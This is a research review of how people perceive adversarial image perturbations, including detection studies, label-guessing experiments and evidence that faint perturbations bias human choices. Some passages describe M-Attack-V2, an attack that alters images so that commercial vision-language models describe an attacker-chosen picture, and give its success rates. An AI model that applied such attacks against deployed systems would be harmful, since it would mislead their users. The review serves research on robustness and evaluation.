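People can see a contrast of 1.7% if the pattern is coarse enough. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. For each fineness, they lower the contrast until the viewer can only just make out the stripes. The contrast sensitivity function plots the results. Under good light, people are most sensitive at around 2 to 5 cycles per degree, where they can see stripes with a contrast of half a per cent or less. As the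 stripes get finer than this, people need more contrast to see them. Acuity is the finest pattern a person can resolve at any contrast. Someone with normal (20/20) vision can resolve about 30 cycles per degree and the sharpest eyes reach 50 or 60, but only when the stripes are close to pure black and white.

The finest pattern an image can hold has one light pixel and one dark pixel per cycle. How fine it looks depends on pixel size and viewing distance, as three examples show. The top row uses the viewing distance (61 cm) and picture width (15.24 cm) from the laboratory of Elsayed and colleagues. The contrasts in the last column are round figures for striped patterns on a plain background, and they vary with the viewer and screen brightness.

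| Viewing conditions | Pixels per degree | Finest pattern (cycles per degree) | Contrast needed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224-pixel picture enlarged to 15 cm, seen from 61 cm | 16 | 8 | 0.5% to 1% |
| Desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 61 cm | 40 | 20 | A few per cent |
| Phone with 460 pixels per inch, seen from 30 cm | 95 | 47 | Tens of per cent |

A pattern of one grey level up and down has a contrast of 1.7%, so it should be visible on the enlarged picture if the background is plain. The same file is probably too faint on the desktop monitor and far too faint on the phone. Even a pattern of 16 grey levels up and down might not show on the phone if it were perfectly regular. We therefore cannot predict from ε alone whether people will see a perturbation.

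Real speckle is irregular. If the signs were random, neighbouring pixels would often move in the same direction by chance, forming clumps that add a coarser pattern to the fine one. Averaging over a block of 4 by 4 pixels typically shrinks the change to a quarter of its size, because the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. For a speckle of one grey level, that leaves a contrast of about 0.4% between blocks. On the desktop monitor, alternating blocks of this size make about 5 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive and can just about detect a contrast of 0.4%. For 8 grey levels, the blocks differ by about 3.4%, well above what the eye needs. Attackers' signs are not random, and some attacks produce larger clumps than chance would, which makes their speckle easier to see at the same ε.

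The attack chooses the signs for red, green and blue separately, so many of the changes shift a pixel's colour more than its brightness. People are worse at seeing fine patterns of colour than fine patterns of brightness, which makes these changes harder to notice.

### Away from the centre of gaze, and against texture

A network receives every part of an image in equal detail, but a person does not. Elsayed and colleagues explain that the eye's resolution is high in roughly the central 5 degrees of the visual field and falls steadily further out. Fine speckle near the edge of a picture can therefore be invisible to someone looking at the middle. People who are free to look around can inspect each part in turn, so this limit matters most when an experimenter shows a picture too briefly for the eyes to move.

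Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations around this limit. They computed the perturbations on ten networks, each with a blurring step in front of it. The blur increased with distance from the centre of gaze, by an amount based on measurements of the macaque visual system and on the viewer's distance from the screen. This removed detail that the eye would lose, so the perturbations had to rely on detail that a viewer could pick up.

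The image underneath also affects visibility, because a faint pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar fineness, an effect called masking. Strong texture can raise the contrast a viewer needs to see the faint pattern by several times. Fur, feathers, grass and leaves hide speckle well, while clear sky, smooth skin and blurred backgrounds do not. FGSM uses the same ε for sky and fur, so its changes are easier to see in the sky.

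Masking also helps explain why a speckle of one grey level, which people could see on a plain grey card, usually goes unnoticed in a photograph. The thresholds in the table come from ideal conditions, in which the viewer knows what pattern to expect and nothing else is on the screen, so researchers have to ask people what they notice in actual photographs.

### Asking people whether a picture has changed

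When researchers call a change "imperceptible", they are often guessing. Eddoubi and colleagues write that attackers' changes are "often imperceptible", but their limits go up to 32 grey levels. Elsayed and colleagues chose that limit because viewers could notice the change on a screen. They also point out that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible. If it did, nobody could make one for people, because a change that altered a person's answer would have altered what that person saw.

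Redgrave and Czajka tested visibility with 330 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten bird photographs, each in a clean version and in four versions altered by up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and said whether each picture had been altered. Beforehand, they saw two altered examples next to clean pictures, one changed by up to 8 grey levels and one by up to 1, so they knew what to look for and how faint it could be. They almost always missed the faintest changes, but they spotted most of the pictures altered by up to 4 grey levels and more than 80% of those altered by up to 8.

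A detection rate like 80% means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean pictures that people wrongly call altered, because someone who called every picture altered would score 100%. Redgrave and Czajka show the false-alarm rate in a chart but do not state the number. Their design also gave people a reason to answer "altered" often, since four in five pictures were. But anyone who did so regardless of the picture would also have flagged many of the one-level changes, and people mostly missed those. The high score at 8 grey levels must therefore come largely from what people saw.

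In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used perturbations to stop image generators from learning to imitate a person from a few photographs. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs, one original and one altered, with 30 pairs for each limit on the change per pixel. The volunteers could answer that the left or right one was altered, or that both were the same. They were correct 35% of the time when the limit was 4 grey levels, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

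Xu and colleagues' conclusion that volunteers were guessing at 4 grey levels is open to doubt. It rests on the fact that a random choice among three answers is right a third of the time. But every pair contained an altered photograph, so "both are the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, not 33%. If many volunteers did that, a score of 35% would mean that others had seen the change. Settling this would require knowing how often volunteers picked the wrong photograph rather than "the same", but the researchers report only the total error rate, which combines the two. The Z-score they give for each limit adds no separate evidence, because it is almost entirely a conversion of the same percentages to another scale.

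Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported much lower numbers in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, alters an image so that commercial AI models describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one as altered or clean. When pixel values could change by at most 16 grey levels, participants flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. With a limit of 8, they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones.

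| Study | Pictures and task | Limit (grey levels) | Altered pictures identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds, one at a time | 4 | Most | In a chart only |
| | | 8 | Over 80% | In a chart only |
| Xu and colleagues | Faces, side by side with the original | 4 | 35% | No unaltered pairs |
| | | 8 | 60.8% | No unaltered pairs |
| | | 16 | 88.3% | No unaltered pairs |
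| Zhao and colleagues | Mixed photographs, one at a time | 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| | | 16 | 42% | 2% |

### Why the results disagree

At 8 grey levels, people identified anywhere from about a quarter to more than four fifths of the altered pictures. Part of this gap comes from how willing they were to answer "altered". Participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues were very cautious, giving that answer for only 2% of unaltered pictures, and cautious people fail to report many alterations they half suspect.

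Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Its simplest version assumes that each picture gives the viewer an impression of "alteredness" that varies in a bell curve, with a higher average for altered pictures, and that the viewer says "altered" above some cut-off. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d*′. It comes from the two rates that Zhao and colleagues report:

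*d*′ = *z*(share of altered pictures flagged) − *z*(share of clean pictures flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. At 16 grey levels, *d*′ is about 1.85. Viewers with the same eyesight but no leaning towards either answer would have flagged about 82% of the altered pictures and 18% of the clean ones. At 8 grey levels, *d*′ is about 0.88, and such viewers would have flagged about 67% of the altered pictures and 33% of the clean ones. These figures are rough because they rest on averages over many people. But they suggest that 42% greatly understates how well the participants could tell altered pictures from clean ones, and that Zhao and colleagues' claim that 58% of the images "pass the human check" depends heavily on how cautious the checkers are.

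The tasks also differed in other ways. The volunteers who judged faces saw the original beside the altered copy, which makes a small difference easier to find, and smooth skin does little to hide it. The participants who judged birds saw examples first and then saw each photograph five times, so they could compare versions from memory. The perturbations also differed in strength, because ε only limits the largest change allowed. With a limit of 8 grey levels, M-Attack-V2 changed pixel values by about 6 on average, whereas the one-step method behind the panda would have changed almost all of them by the full 8.

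Screens are the largest unknown, because the three papers describe their pictures and tasks but give no viewing distances or screen sizes. A perturbation that is easy to see on a large monitor can be invisible on a phone, so without these details we cannot place the results on the contrast sensitivity curve. The results do agree that detection improves as the perturbation limit rises, and that somewhere between 4 and 16 grey levels a large share of attentive people can tell that a picture has changed. People who do not know to look for changes would presumably notice fewer.

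Attackers who know a network's gradient do not need to go near that range, since one grey level ruined the bird classifiers. Attackers who cannot inspect the model often do, because larger changes succeed more often, though people are also more likely to notice them. In one set of tests by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 13% of cases with a limit of 4 grey levels, 44% with 8 and 68% with 16.

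### Distance scores do not measure visibility

Studies with people are slow, so many papers instead report a number calculated from the two images. The simplest scores use only the differences between pixel values. The *ℓ*<sub>∞</sub> distance is the largest single change, which is what ε limits. The *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> distance squares them first, so large changes count for more. Researchers often divide the last two by the number of values to get an average.

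None of these three distances depends on where the changes are. Suppose we raise half the pixels of a grey square by 8 grey levels and lower the other half by 8. If the raised and lowered pixels alternate, they form a fine pattern that disappears when the viewer steps back. If all the raised pixels are on the left, the square has a light half and a dark half, with a visible edge down the middle. Both squares are equally far from the original by all three measures. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce large distances, even though a viewer would not notice the shift.

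Zhao and colleagues showed the problem in a second test, which used real attacks. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all limited to changes of 16 grey levels. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The average changes below are the reported *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> distances, read as averages per pixel value and converted to grey levels.

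| Attack | Average change (grey levels) | Share of its images that participants picked |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 54% |
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 84% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 30% |

AnyAttack changed the pixels less than SSA-CWA, by both the *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> and the *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> distance, but people picked AnyAttack's images far more often. M-Attack-V2 changed the pixels about a quarter more than M-Attack, with almost no effect on people's choices. Distance is still of some use as a guide, since the two attacks with the smallest changes were also the least conspicuous, but ranking by distance puts the two most conspicuous attacks in the wrong order.

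The percentages in this test are relative and don't measure how often participants detected a change. All 40 images were altered, although participants had been told otherwise, and each participant had to pick exactly 20, so the four percentages had to average 50% however visible the perturbations were. M-Attack's score of 30% means that its images looked less altered than the others, not that 70% of them looked clean.

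More elaborate scores are designed to reflect human vision. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across the two images, and identical images score 1. Xu and colleagues report 0.9862 for their faces with changes limited to 4 grey levels. The scale has no mark at which people begin to see a difference, so a score this close to 1 does not establish that the change is invisible. SSIM also does not account for screen size or viewing distance.

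Another family of scores compares a trained network's internal activity on the two images. LPIPS, the best known, also adjusts the comparison to fit people's judgements of which images look alike. In the panda paper, Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out a problem with using this approach on adversarial examples. If two images that look the same to people can belong to completely different classes in a network's internal representation, distance in that representation is a poor measure of visible difference. An attacker designs the perturbation to disturb the activity of networks, so the score may register it even when a viewer would see no change.

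### Noticing a change without naming a gibbon

Participants in these detection studies didn't have to say how a network would label a picture. A person who flags a bird photograph because the sky looks grainy may have no idea whether the network now labels it a sparrow or a gull. Scores of 80% or 88% therefore show that the change reached people's eyes, but not whether it gave them any usable information about the new label.

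Amplifying the changes to the panda image until they are visible overcomes the limits of the file, the screen and the eye. Elsayed and colleagues state that even then, people cannot recognise any meaningful structure in the changes. If so, faintness is not the only reason that nobody sees a gibbon, and a better screen would show a noisier panda. But this is an observation about a well-known picture, and the team did not ask a group of people to choose between "gibbon" and other labels. Researchers also dispute whether visual acuity explains why people don't see the gibbon.

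In one later experiment, perturbations of only two grey levels slightly biased people's choices. A machine can detect a perturbation and still be misled by it. Zhao and colleagues tried M-Attack-V2 on GPT-o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons. In some cases the model described the image as odd, once using the word "glitchy", and in some it inspected the suspicious area more closely. It still described something close to the attacker's target picture.

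## Experiments in which people guess the network's label

Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess the network's label instead of asking whether a picture had changed. In eight online experiments, they told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". Participants then saw images that had fooled a real network and, in all but one experiment, guessed which label the network had given. In this task, a participant can choose "bagel" for a golden blob while being sure it is not a bagel.

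### Five sets of visible patterns

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last. They removed those who quit early or clicked through too fast, which left 1,595 of the 1,800. The images came in five sets, all made by other researchers to fool networks.

The first set was 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet. In Experiment 1, participants saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's label for it and the label of another image in the set. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. Participants could have chosen "bagel" over "pinwheel" just because an image was golden, so Experiment 2 offered AlexNet's first and second choices for each image, in this case "bagel" and "pretzel". Agreement fell but stayed above chance. Experiment 3a offered all 48 labels at once. Experiment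 3b did the same but asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. The results were almost identical, so the agreement did not depend on people's ideas about how machines work.

Experiment 4 used eight images that look like television static. Participants saw all eight with five photographs from one category, such as robins, and chose the static image that best matched the photographs. They improved with practice. Zhou and Firestone noticed that a very close look can reveal a small object-like shape in each image, often near the centre, so the static may be less featureless than it seems.

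The other three sets began with something recognisable. Experiment 5 used 100 of the handwritten digits that Papernot and colleagues had altered. Experiment 6 used 22 photographs with a patch of noise in the bottom right corner. The patches came from LaVAN, an attack that can change a network's answer from "daisy" to "jaguar" by altering about 2% of the pixels. Experiment 7 used 106 computer-rendered objects, such as an orange with a surface texture that made a network label it "power drill" from several angles.

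People can see the pattern in each of these sets, none of which contains the panda or any other photograph covered in faint speckle.

The altered digits are the most similar to the panda, because the original is still obvious after the change. Papernot and colleagues had asked 203 people to identify altered digits, and the participants gave the original digit 95% of the time. Zhou and Firestone then made participants choose from the other nine digits, and they picked the network's answer slightly more often than chance. So people can read an image correctly and still have some information about the network's mistake, and this might also be true of the panda.

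### How much people agreed with the network

Zhou and Firestone gave the average agreement only for Experiment 1. For the other experiments, they reported how many participants scored above chance, because they argued that raw accuracy also depends on things like attention and motivation. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this count makes weak agreement look strong. Someone who guesses blindly among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, and half of those who matched it exactly once. By that method, about 45% of people guessing blindly would be counted as scoring above chance.

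This objection concerns the size of the effect. Real participants scored 88% and 90% in the two experiments with 48 labels, far above 45%. Dujmović and colleagues accept that agreement was better than chance, but in this count a person who matched the network twice counts the same as one who matched it 48 times. They therefore calculated the average agreement for every experiment.

Scores are hard to compare when the number of options differs. A crude correction assumes that participants either know the network's answer or guess blindly:

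share known = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The last column of the table applies it to the averages.

| Experiment | Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | Same | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% | 23% |
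| 3a | Same | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 3b | Same | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | Static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 5 | Altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| 6 | Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | Rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% | 19% |

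Experiments 1 and 3a used the same images, but the all-or-nothing assumption implies that people knew 48% of the answers in Experiment 1 and only 8% in Experiment 3a. These figures are too far apart for the assumption to be right. More likely, people had hints, such as "something round and golden". A hint like that is often enough to reject one random label, but it may leave a dozen candidates among 48.

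The detailed results from Experiment 3a fit this. AlexNet's label was the most popular answer for only 12 of the 48 images. It ranked ninth on average, whereas a label unrelated to the image would rank about 24th. Zhou and Firestone emphasised that the label was among the top five for 63% of the images. Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that none of the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b matched AlexNet on half the images, and that a few images raised the average, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence.

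The digits, which are the nearest thing to the panda, produced the weakest result in the table.

### Closer alternatives and other images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people. The first tested whether participants were relying on hints. It used ten of the patterned images, with four labels for each. When the three labels other than the network's were random, participants agreed with the network on 49.8% of images. A second group chose from labels that all shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network labels an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, and this group's choices for it were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement in this group was 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

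The team chose the competing labels by eye, and alternatives that are tempting enough can push agreement below chance, as happened in their fifth experiment. People can therefore score near 25% even when the images give them some information. They probably inferred from the orange curve that the answer was something that glows, but that fits all four labels.

Another experiment compared different fooling images for the same category. Nguyen and colleagues had made five for each category, and 100 people picked the most and least convincing of the five. New participants then chose the network's label well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, though the network was equally confident about both. People also scored at chance on images resembling television static that were evolved to fool a network trained on handwritten digits.

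The fifth experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks, including GoogLeNet, the network in the panda figure, gave the same label. If an attack that fools many networks exploits something general about vision, people should find the networks' labels for these images easier to guess. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random. When the alternatives were competing labels, they chose it slightly less often than chance, much as they had with images not selected for agreement between networks.

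The fourth experiment is the most relevant to the panda image because it used the same family of attack. The researchers started with random pixels and repeatedly applied a method based on FGSM until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the image a chosen label with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images with five photographs of something, such as a robin, and chose the image that contained it. They were right about a third of the time, which is chance, and did not do significantly better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone's participants had scored 29% on static made by an evolutionary algorithm, where chance was 12.5%, so the way static is made seems to affect whether people can recognize anything in it.

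### Eyesight or object recognition?

Both teams accept that people cannot read some adversarial images, but they disagree about why. Zhou and Firestone argue that people's failure to read noise like that in the panda image reflects the limits of eyes and displays more than how people recognise objects. If the screen or the eye loses the faint contrast, people might miss the gibbon even if their brains and the network judged objects by the same features.

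Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, extended this into a general argument. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, which suggests that they know something about gravity and that they drop their toys probably because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone asks researchers who compare people with networks to make a similar allowance by removing or equalising handicaps that only one side has. Elsayed and colleagues did this by putting a model of the eye's blur in front of their networks, and Zhou and Firestone did it by limiting people to labels that the network could use.

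Firestone writes that, for all we know, people too could detect the regularities in some perturbations "if only we were permitted to see them". He also accepts that some differences remain after a fair comparison. In one study he cites, nine networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, so poor human eyesight cannot explain that difference.

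Dujmović and colleagues gave two reasons for doubting that eyesight is the main explanation. First, the same algorithm produced some images that people could read and others that they could not. It would be odd if the network relied on invisible detail only in the second group. Second, many attacks use changes that people can see. When an attacker changes the colours of a photograph or shows an object in an unusual pose, people still recognise the object but the network does not. The researchers argue that in such cases networks rely on features that people see but ignore.

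This reply is persuasive for fooling images. The convincing and unconvincing "penguin" images are both bold patterns that anyone can see, so better eyesight would not make the unconvincing one look more like a penguin.

More recent work finds that people and networks also disagree about images that people can see clearly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed images so that they resist small changes. The team used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that one network would confidently give it one label and a second network would give it another. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time, while the four networks each matched people's choices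 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

The four scores had to average about 50%, because every choice agreed with one of the two networks and disagreed with the other. One network could still have matched people's choices clearly more often than the others, but none did. A better measure is how often people agreed with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Eyesight cannot explain that gap, because people saw enough in the pictures to agree with one another.

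### How far the reply reaches the panda

The panda's perturbation changes the photograph by only about one grey level, which may be too faint to see. Dujmović and colleagues point out that one algorithm makes both readable and unreadable images, but the patterns they compare are all easy to see, so the comparison tells us little about the panda. Attacks on colour and pose show that networks make mistakes over things people can see, but the panda's perturbation need not be one of them. Eyesight could therefore be decisive for the published panda even if it is irrelevant to the fooling images.

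Their experiment with FGSM-based static comes closer, since participants saw the images at full strength and still found nothing. But those images had no photograph underneath, the researchers had chosen the labels in advance, and the attack took many steps instead of the panda's one. Also, an attack that starts from random pixels and stops once the network is confident may have changed each pixel only a little. Participants would then have seen mostly the random starting image, which hides a small change at least as well as fur does, so they may have faced the same difficulty as people who look at the panda.

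The argument from eyesight is also incomplete. It can explain why nobody sees a gibbon when pixels change by one grey level, but many people notice changes of 8 or 16 levels. If faintness were the only obstacle, people should start to guess the network's label at about the level where they start to notice the speckle. Neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues tested this.

Some evidence suggests that when a perturbation is made easy to see, people might find the wrong animal in it. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) took 200 photographs from 20 classes, including the giant panda. For each photograph, they computed untargeted perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies for each network. They averaged the 2,700 results into one pattern and amplified it. Groups of twelve people then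 matched each pattern to one of the 20 classes.

The participants named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Each averaged pattern looked something like a photographic negative of the object, and adding it to the picture weakens the features that identify the object. This fits with how FGSM lowers the score for "panda". A person who studied such a pattern for the panda would be more likely to see a panda in it than a gibbon.

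But the panda's speckle came from one network, and Menn and colleagues report that perturbations from a single network look like noise. They did not test those on people. They used the network VGG-16 as a stand-in, and it identified the original class about 5% of the time, which is chance. For targeted attacks, they print examples in which traits of the target appear after averaging. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the cat's fur turned more orange and its stripes became stronger. They chose closely related classes because the changes from different networks tend to cancel out when the classes are far apart.

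### The missing gibbon experiment

Searches of the literature found no experiment in which people had to name the adversarial label of a photograph altered by FGSM or a similar method. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment, but participants were told the class and asked which of two almost identical pictures looked more like it, so they didn't have to work out the label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify small CIFAR-10 pictures altered by common attacks, even with enough time to look. But people who misclassify a picture don't necessarily choose the network's label. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon, and that prediction therefore remains untested.

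A good test would have to offer people options, because a person who cannot name something may still know something about it. Lepori and Firestone (2020) showed this in *Can you hear me now?*, using sound recordings that a speech-recognition program recognized as commands but that people heard as noise. In earlier work, nobody had managed to write down the hidden words. But when Lepori and Firestone played each recording forwards and backwards, people could tell which version contained English. People could also complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums hidden in such recordings. The parallel with the panda is imperfect, because those recordings began as real sentences and some of the speech survived, whereas the speckle added to the panda was not made from a picture of a gibbon.

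The choice of options matters just as much. If the alternatives for the panda were "gibbon" and "toaster", most people would choose "gibbon" even for the unaltered photograph, because a panda looks more like an ape than a toaster. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in one part of their study by offering two wrong labels and perturbing the image towards one or the other. A gibbon experiment could do the same with, for example, "gibbon" and "lemur", using targeted FGSM to perturb half the copies of each photograph towards "gibbon" and half towards "lemur". A general preference for either answer would cancel out, and blind guessing would score 50%. Because the original attack was untargeted, the experimenters would also want to test photographs altered by an untargeted attack, using copies with the same speckle turned upside down as controls.

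The experiment would need new photographs, since many people already know the answer for the panda. It should repeat the test at several strengths, perhaps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, with lossless files, a fixed viewing distance and a check that the network still mislabels each saved file. One group could see the speckle alone, amplified on a plain grey background. An 80% chance of detecting a true score of 52% would require about 4,900 independent judgements at each strength, or roughly 25 pictures for each of 200 people. Detecting a true score of 55% would require only about 780 judgements.

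If people scored above 50% when pixels changed by only one grey level, Zhou and Firestone's doubt would be wrong. If people scored at chance on faint speckle but did better once they could see it, that would support Zhou and Firestone's view that the limits of eyesight hide the label. If people still scored at chance when the speckle was amplified and easy to see, eyesight could not be the whole reason, and the likelier explanation would be that the speckle contains nothing people can recognise as a gibbon.

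## Experiments in which faint perturbations sway people's choices

Someone who gets a good look at the altered panda answers "panda", which hides any slight pull towards "gibbon". Veerabadran and colleagues call the original object the predominant signal and the perturbation the subordinate one. To test whether people respond to the perturbation, an experimenter has to keep the original object from deciding the answer. Elsayed and colleagues did this with very brief glimpses, and with questions to which both answers were wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues showed two copies of one photograph and asked which looked more like something else. Both copies show the original object equally, so only the perturbations can favour one over the other.

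Goodfellow, who had argued that people are evidently not confused by adversarial examples, was a member of both teams.

### A glimpse of a cat

The 38 participants in the 2018 study saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast random pattern. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, with the same pair used throughout a session. The short display made people err even on unaltered pictures, so a small influence could show up as a change in accuracy. It also left the brain little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, and the networks in the study had no such feedback.

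Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, passing the pictures through a model of the eye's blur first. They aimed each perturbation at the other answer in the pair, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. They changed no pixel by more than 32 grey levels and kept only perturbations that fooled all ten networks. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the object. Two networks not used to make the perturbations misclassified between 57% and 89% of the pictures with upright perturbations. The upside-down perturbations changed these networks' answers on at most 1.5% of pictures.

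People also made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down, as a control. Each participant judged up to three category pairs, which gave 91 sets of answers, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them. Veerabadran and colleagues later published the same data as their Experiment 1 and put the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

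Those extra errors could have occurred because the perturbations obscured detail. A perturbation computed for a particular cat might blur its ears and whiskers, making the cat harder to recognise without making it look any more like a dog. The same pattern turned upside down, as in the control, might cover the carpet instead. In a follow-up with 50 other people and no time limit, participants misjudged 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore accept that obscured detail may explain some of the original effect.

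The condition in which both answers were wrong is better evidence. The team took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat" by up to 40 grey levels, and made people choose between those two. Obscuring parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", but in all three category pairs, people chose the class the picture had been perturbed towards significantly more than half the time. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. It was clear among people's quicker answers but not among the slowest third. The researchers took this as a sign that people answered fast when the perturbation had given them a definite impression.

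Changes of 32 or 40 grey levels are far larger than those in the panda image. The 2018 paper concluded that its pictures fooled people only under time pressure. Neither large changes nor time pressure turned out to be necessary to measurably bias people's choices.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two copies of a photograph until they chose one. The perturbations came from six networks and changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. Experiment 2 had 389 participants, Experiment 3 had 396 and Experiment 4 had 389, or about 100 for each of four sets of categories. They took part online, on their own computers. Everyone judged 96 perturbed pairs and eight easy ones, such as an unaltered cat beside an unaltered dog. The program removed people who got the easy ones wrong.

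The table uses cats and trucks as the example. The other categories included dogs, birds, bottles, elephants and clocks.

| Experiment | Photograph | First copy | Second copy | Question | Choices that followed the perturbation, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed away from "cat" | Which looks more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Not a cat | Perturbed towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | Which looks more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
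| 4 | Neither a cat nor a truck | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more cat-like? In other blocks: more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four strengths. The bias appeared for every set of categories in every experiment and grew as the limit rose. It was already statistically reliable at a limit of two grey levels in all three experiments.

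The question in Experiment 2 makes sense, since people can readily say which of two cats looks more like a cat. But a perturbation that lowers the networks' score for "cat" may do so by blurring the animal, and one that raises the score may sharpen it. A person who picks the sharper cat could then match the networks' scores without detecting any hidden signal.

Experiment 3 avoids this by starting from a photograph of something else, such as an omelette, and giving both copies the same perturbation, one of them in mirror image. The two perturbations have identical strength and texture, but they may not be equally visible, because the unmirrored one lines up with edges in the photograph. A separate test confirmed that people found that copy more distorted. If they had assumed that the more distorted omelette was the cat-like one, they would have scored above chance without any information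 about cats. Veerabadran and colleagues report a further analysis in which perceived distortion did not account for the choices.

The design of Experiment 4 controls for this. If the copy perturbed towards "cat" is the more distorted of the two, a participant who always picks the more distorted copy will agree with the networks when asked about cats and disagree when asked about trucks, scoring 50% overall. The same holds for a participant who always picks the sharper, brighter or more colourful copy. Participants can score above chance only if their choices depend on the question, which requires the perturbations to contain some information that distinguishes the classes.

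The drawback is that people had to answer a question that makes little sense, such as which of two nearly identical photographs of an omelette looked more like a cat. They may have interpreted the question in different ways, which would add noise to the results and make the bias look smaller than it is.

Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that people responded more to the perturbations that changed a picture's appearance most, as measured by a multi-scale version of the structural similarity index. Participants made few mistakes when classifying single pictures altered by up to 16 grey levels, so the perturbations had not turned the objects into something else. The team also found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the whole effect in Experiment 4. But if the program spread the pairs evenly, each pair got only about 25 judgements, and chance alone would scatter the scores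 of individual pairs so widely that a few unusual ones might not stand out.

Experiment 4 also does not show what the information consists of. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities involving many pixels together. But a cruder cue could produce the same scores. For example, perturbations towards "sheep" might tend to make surfaces look woollier, and those towards "chair" might add straight lines, and people could respond to these differences. Such cues would still be information about the class, but they would make the agreement between people and networks less mysterious.

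### Two points above chance

With perturbations of two grey levels in Experiment 4, people chose in the direction of the perturbation on 52% of trials, against 50% expected by chance. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same kind of choice to a network they had not used to make the perturbations, and it chose in that direction on 85.3% of trials, about 18 times as far above chance as people.

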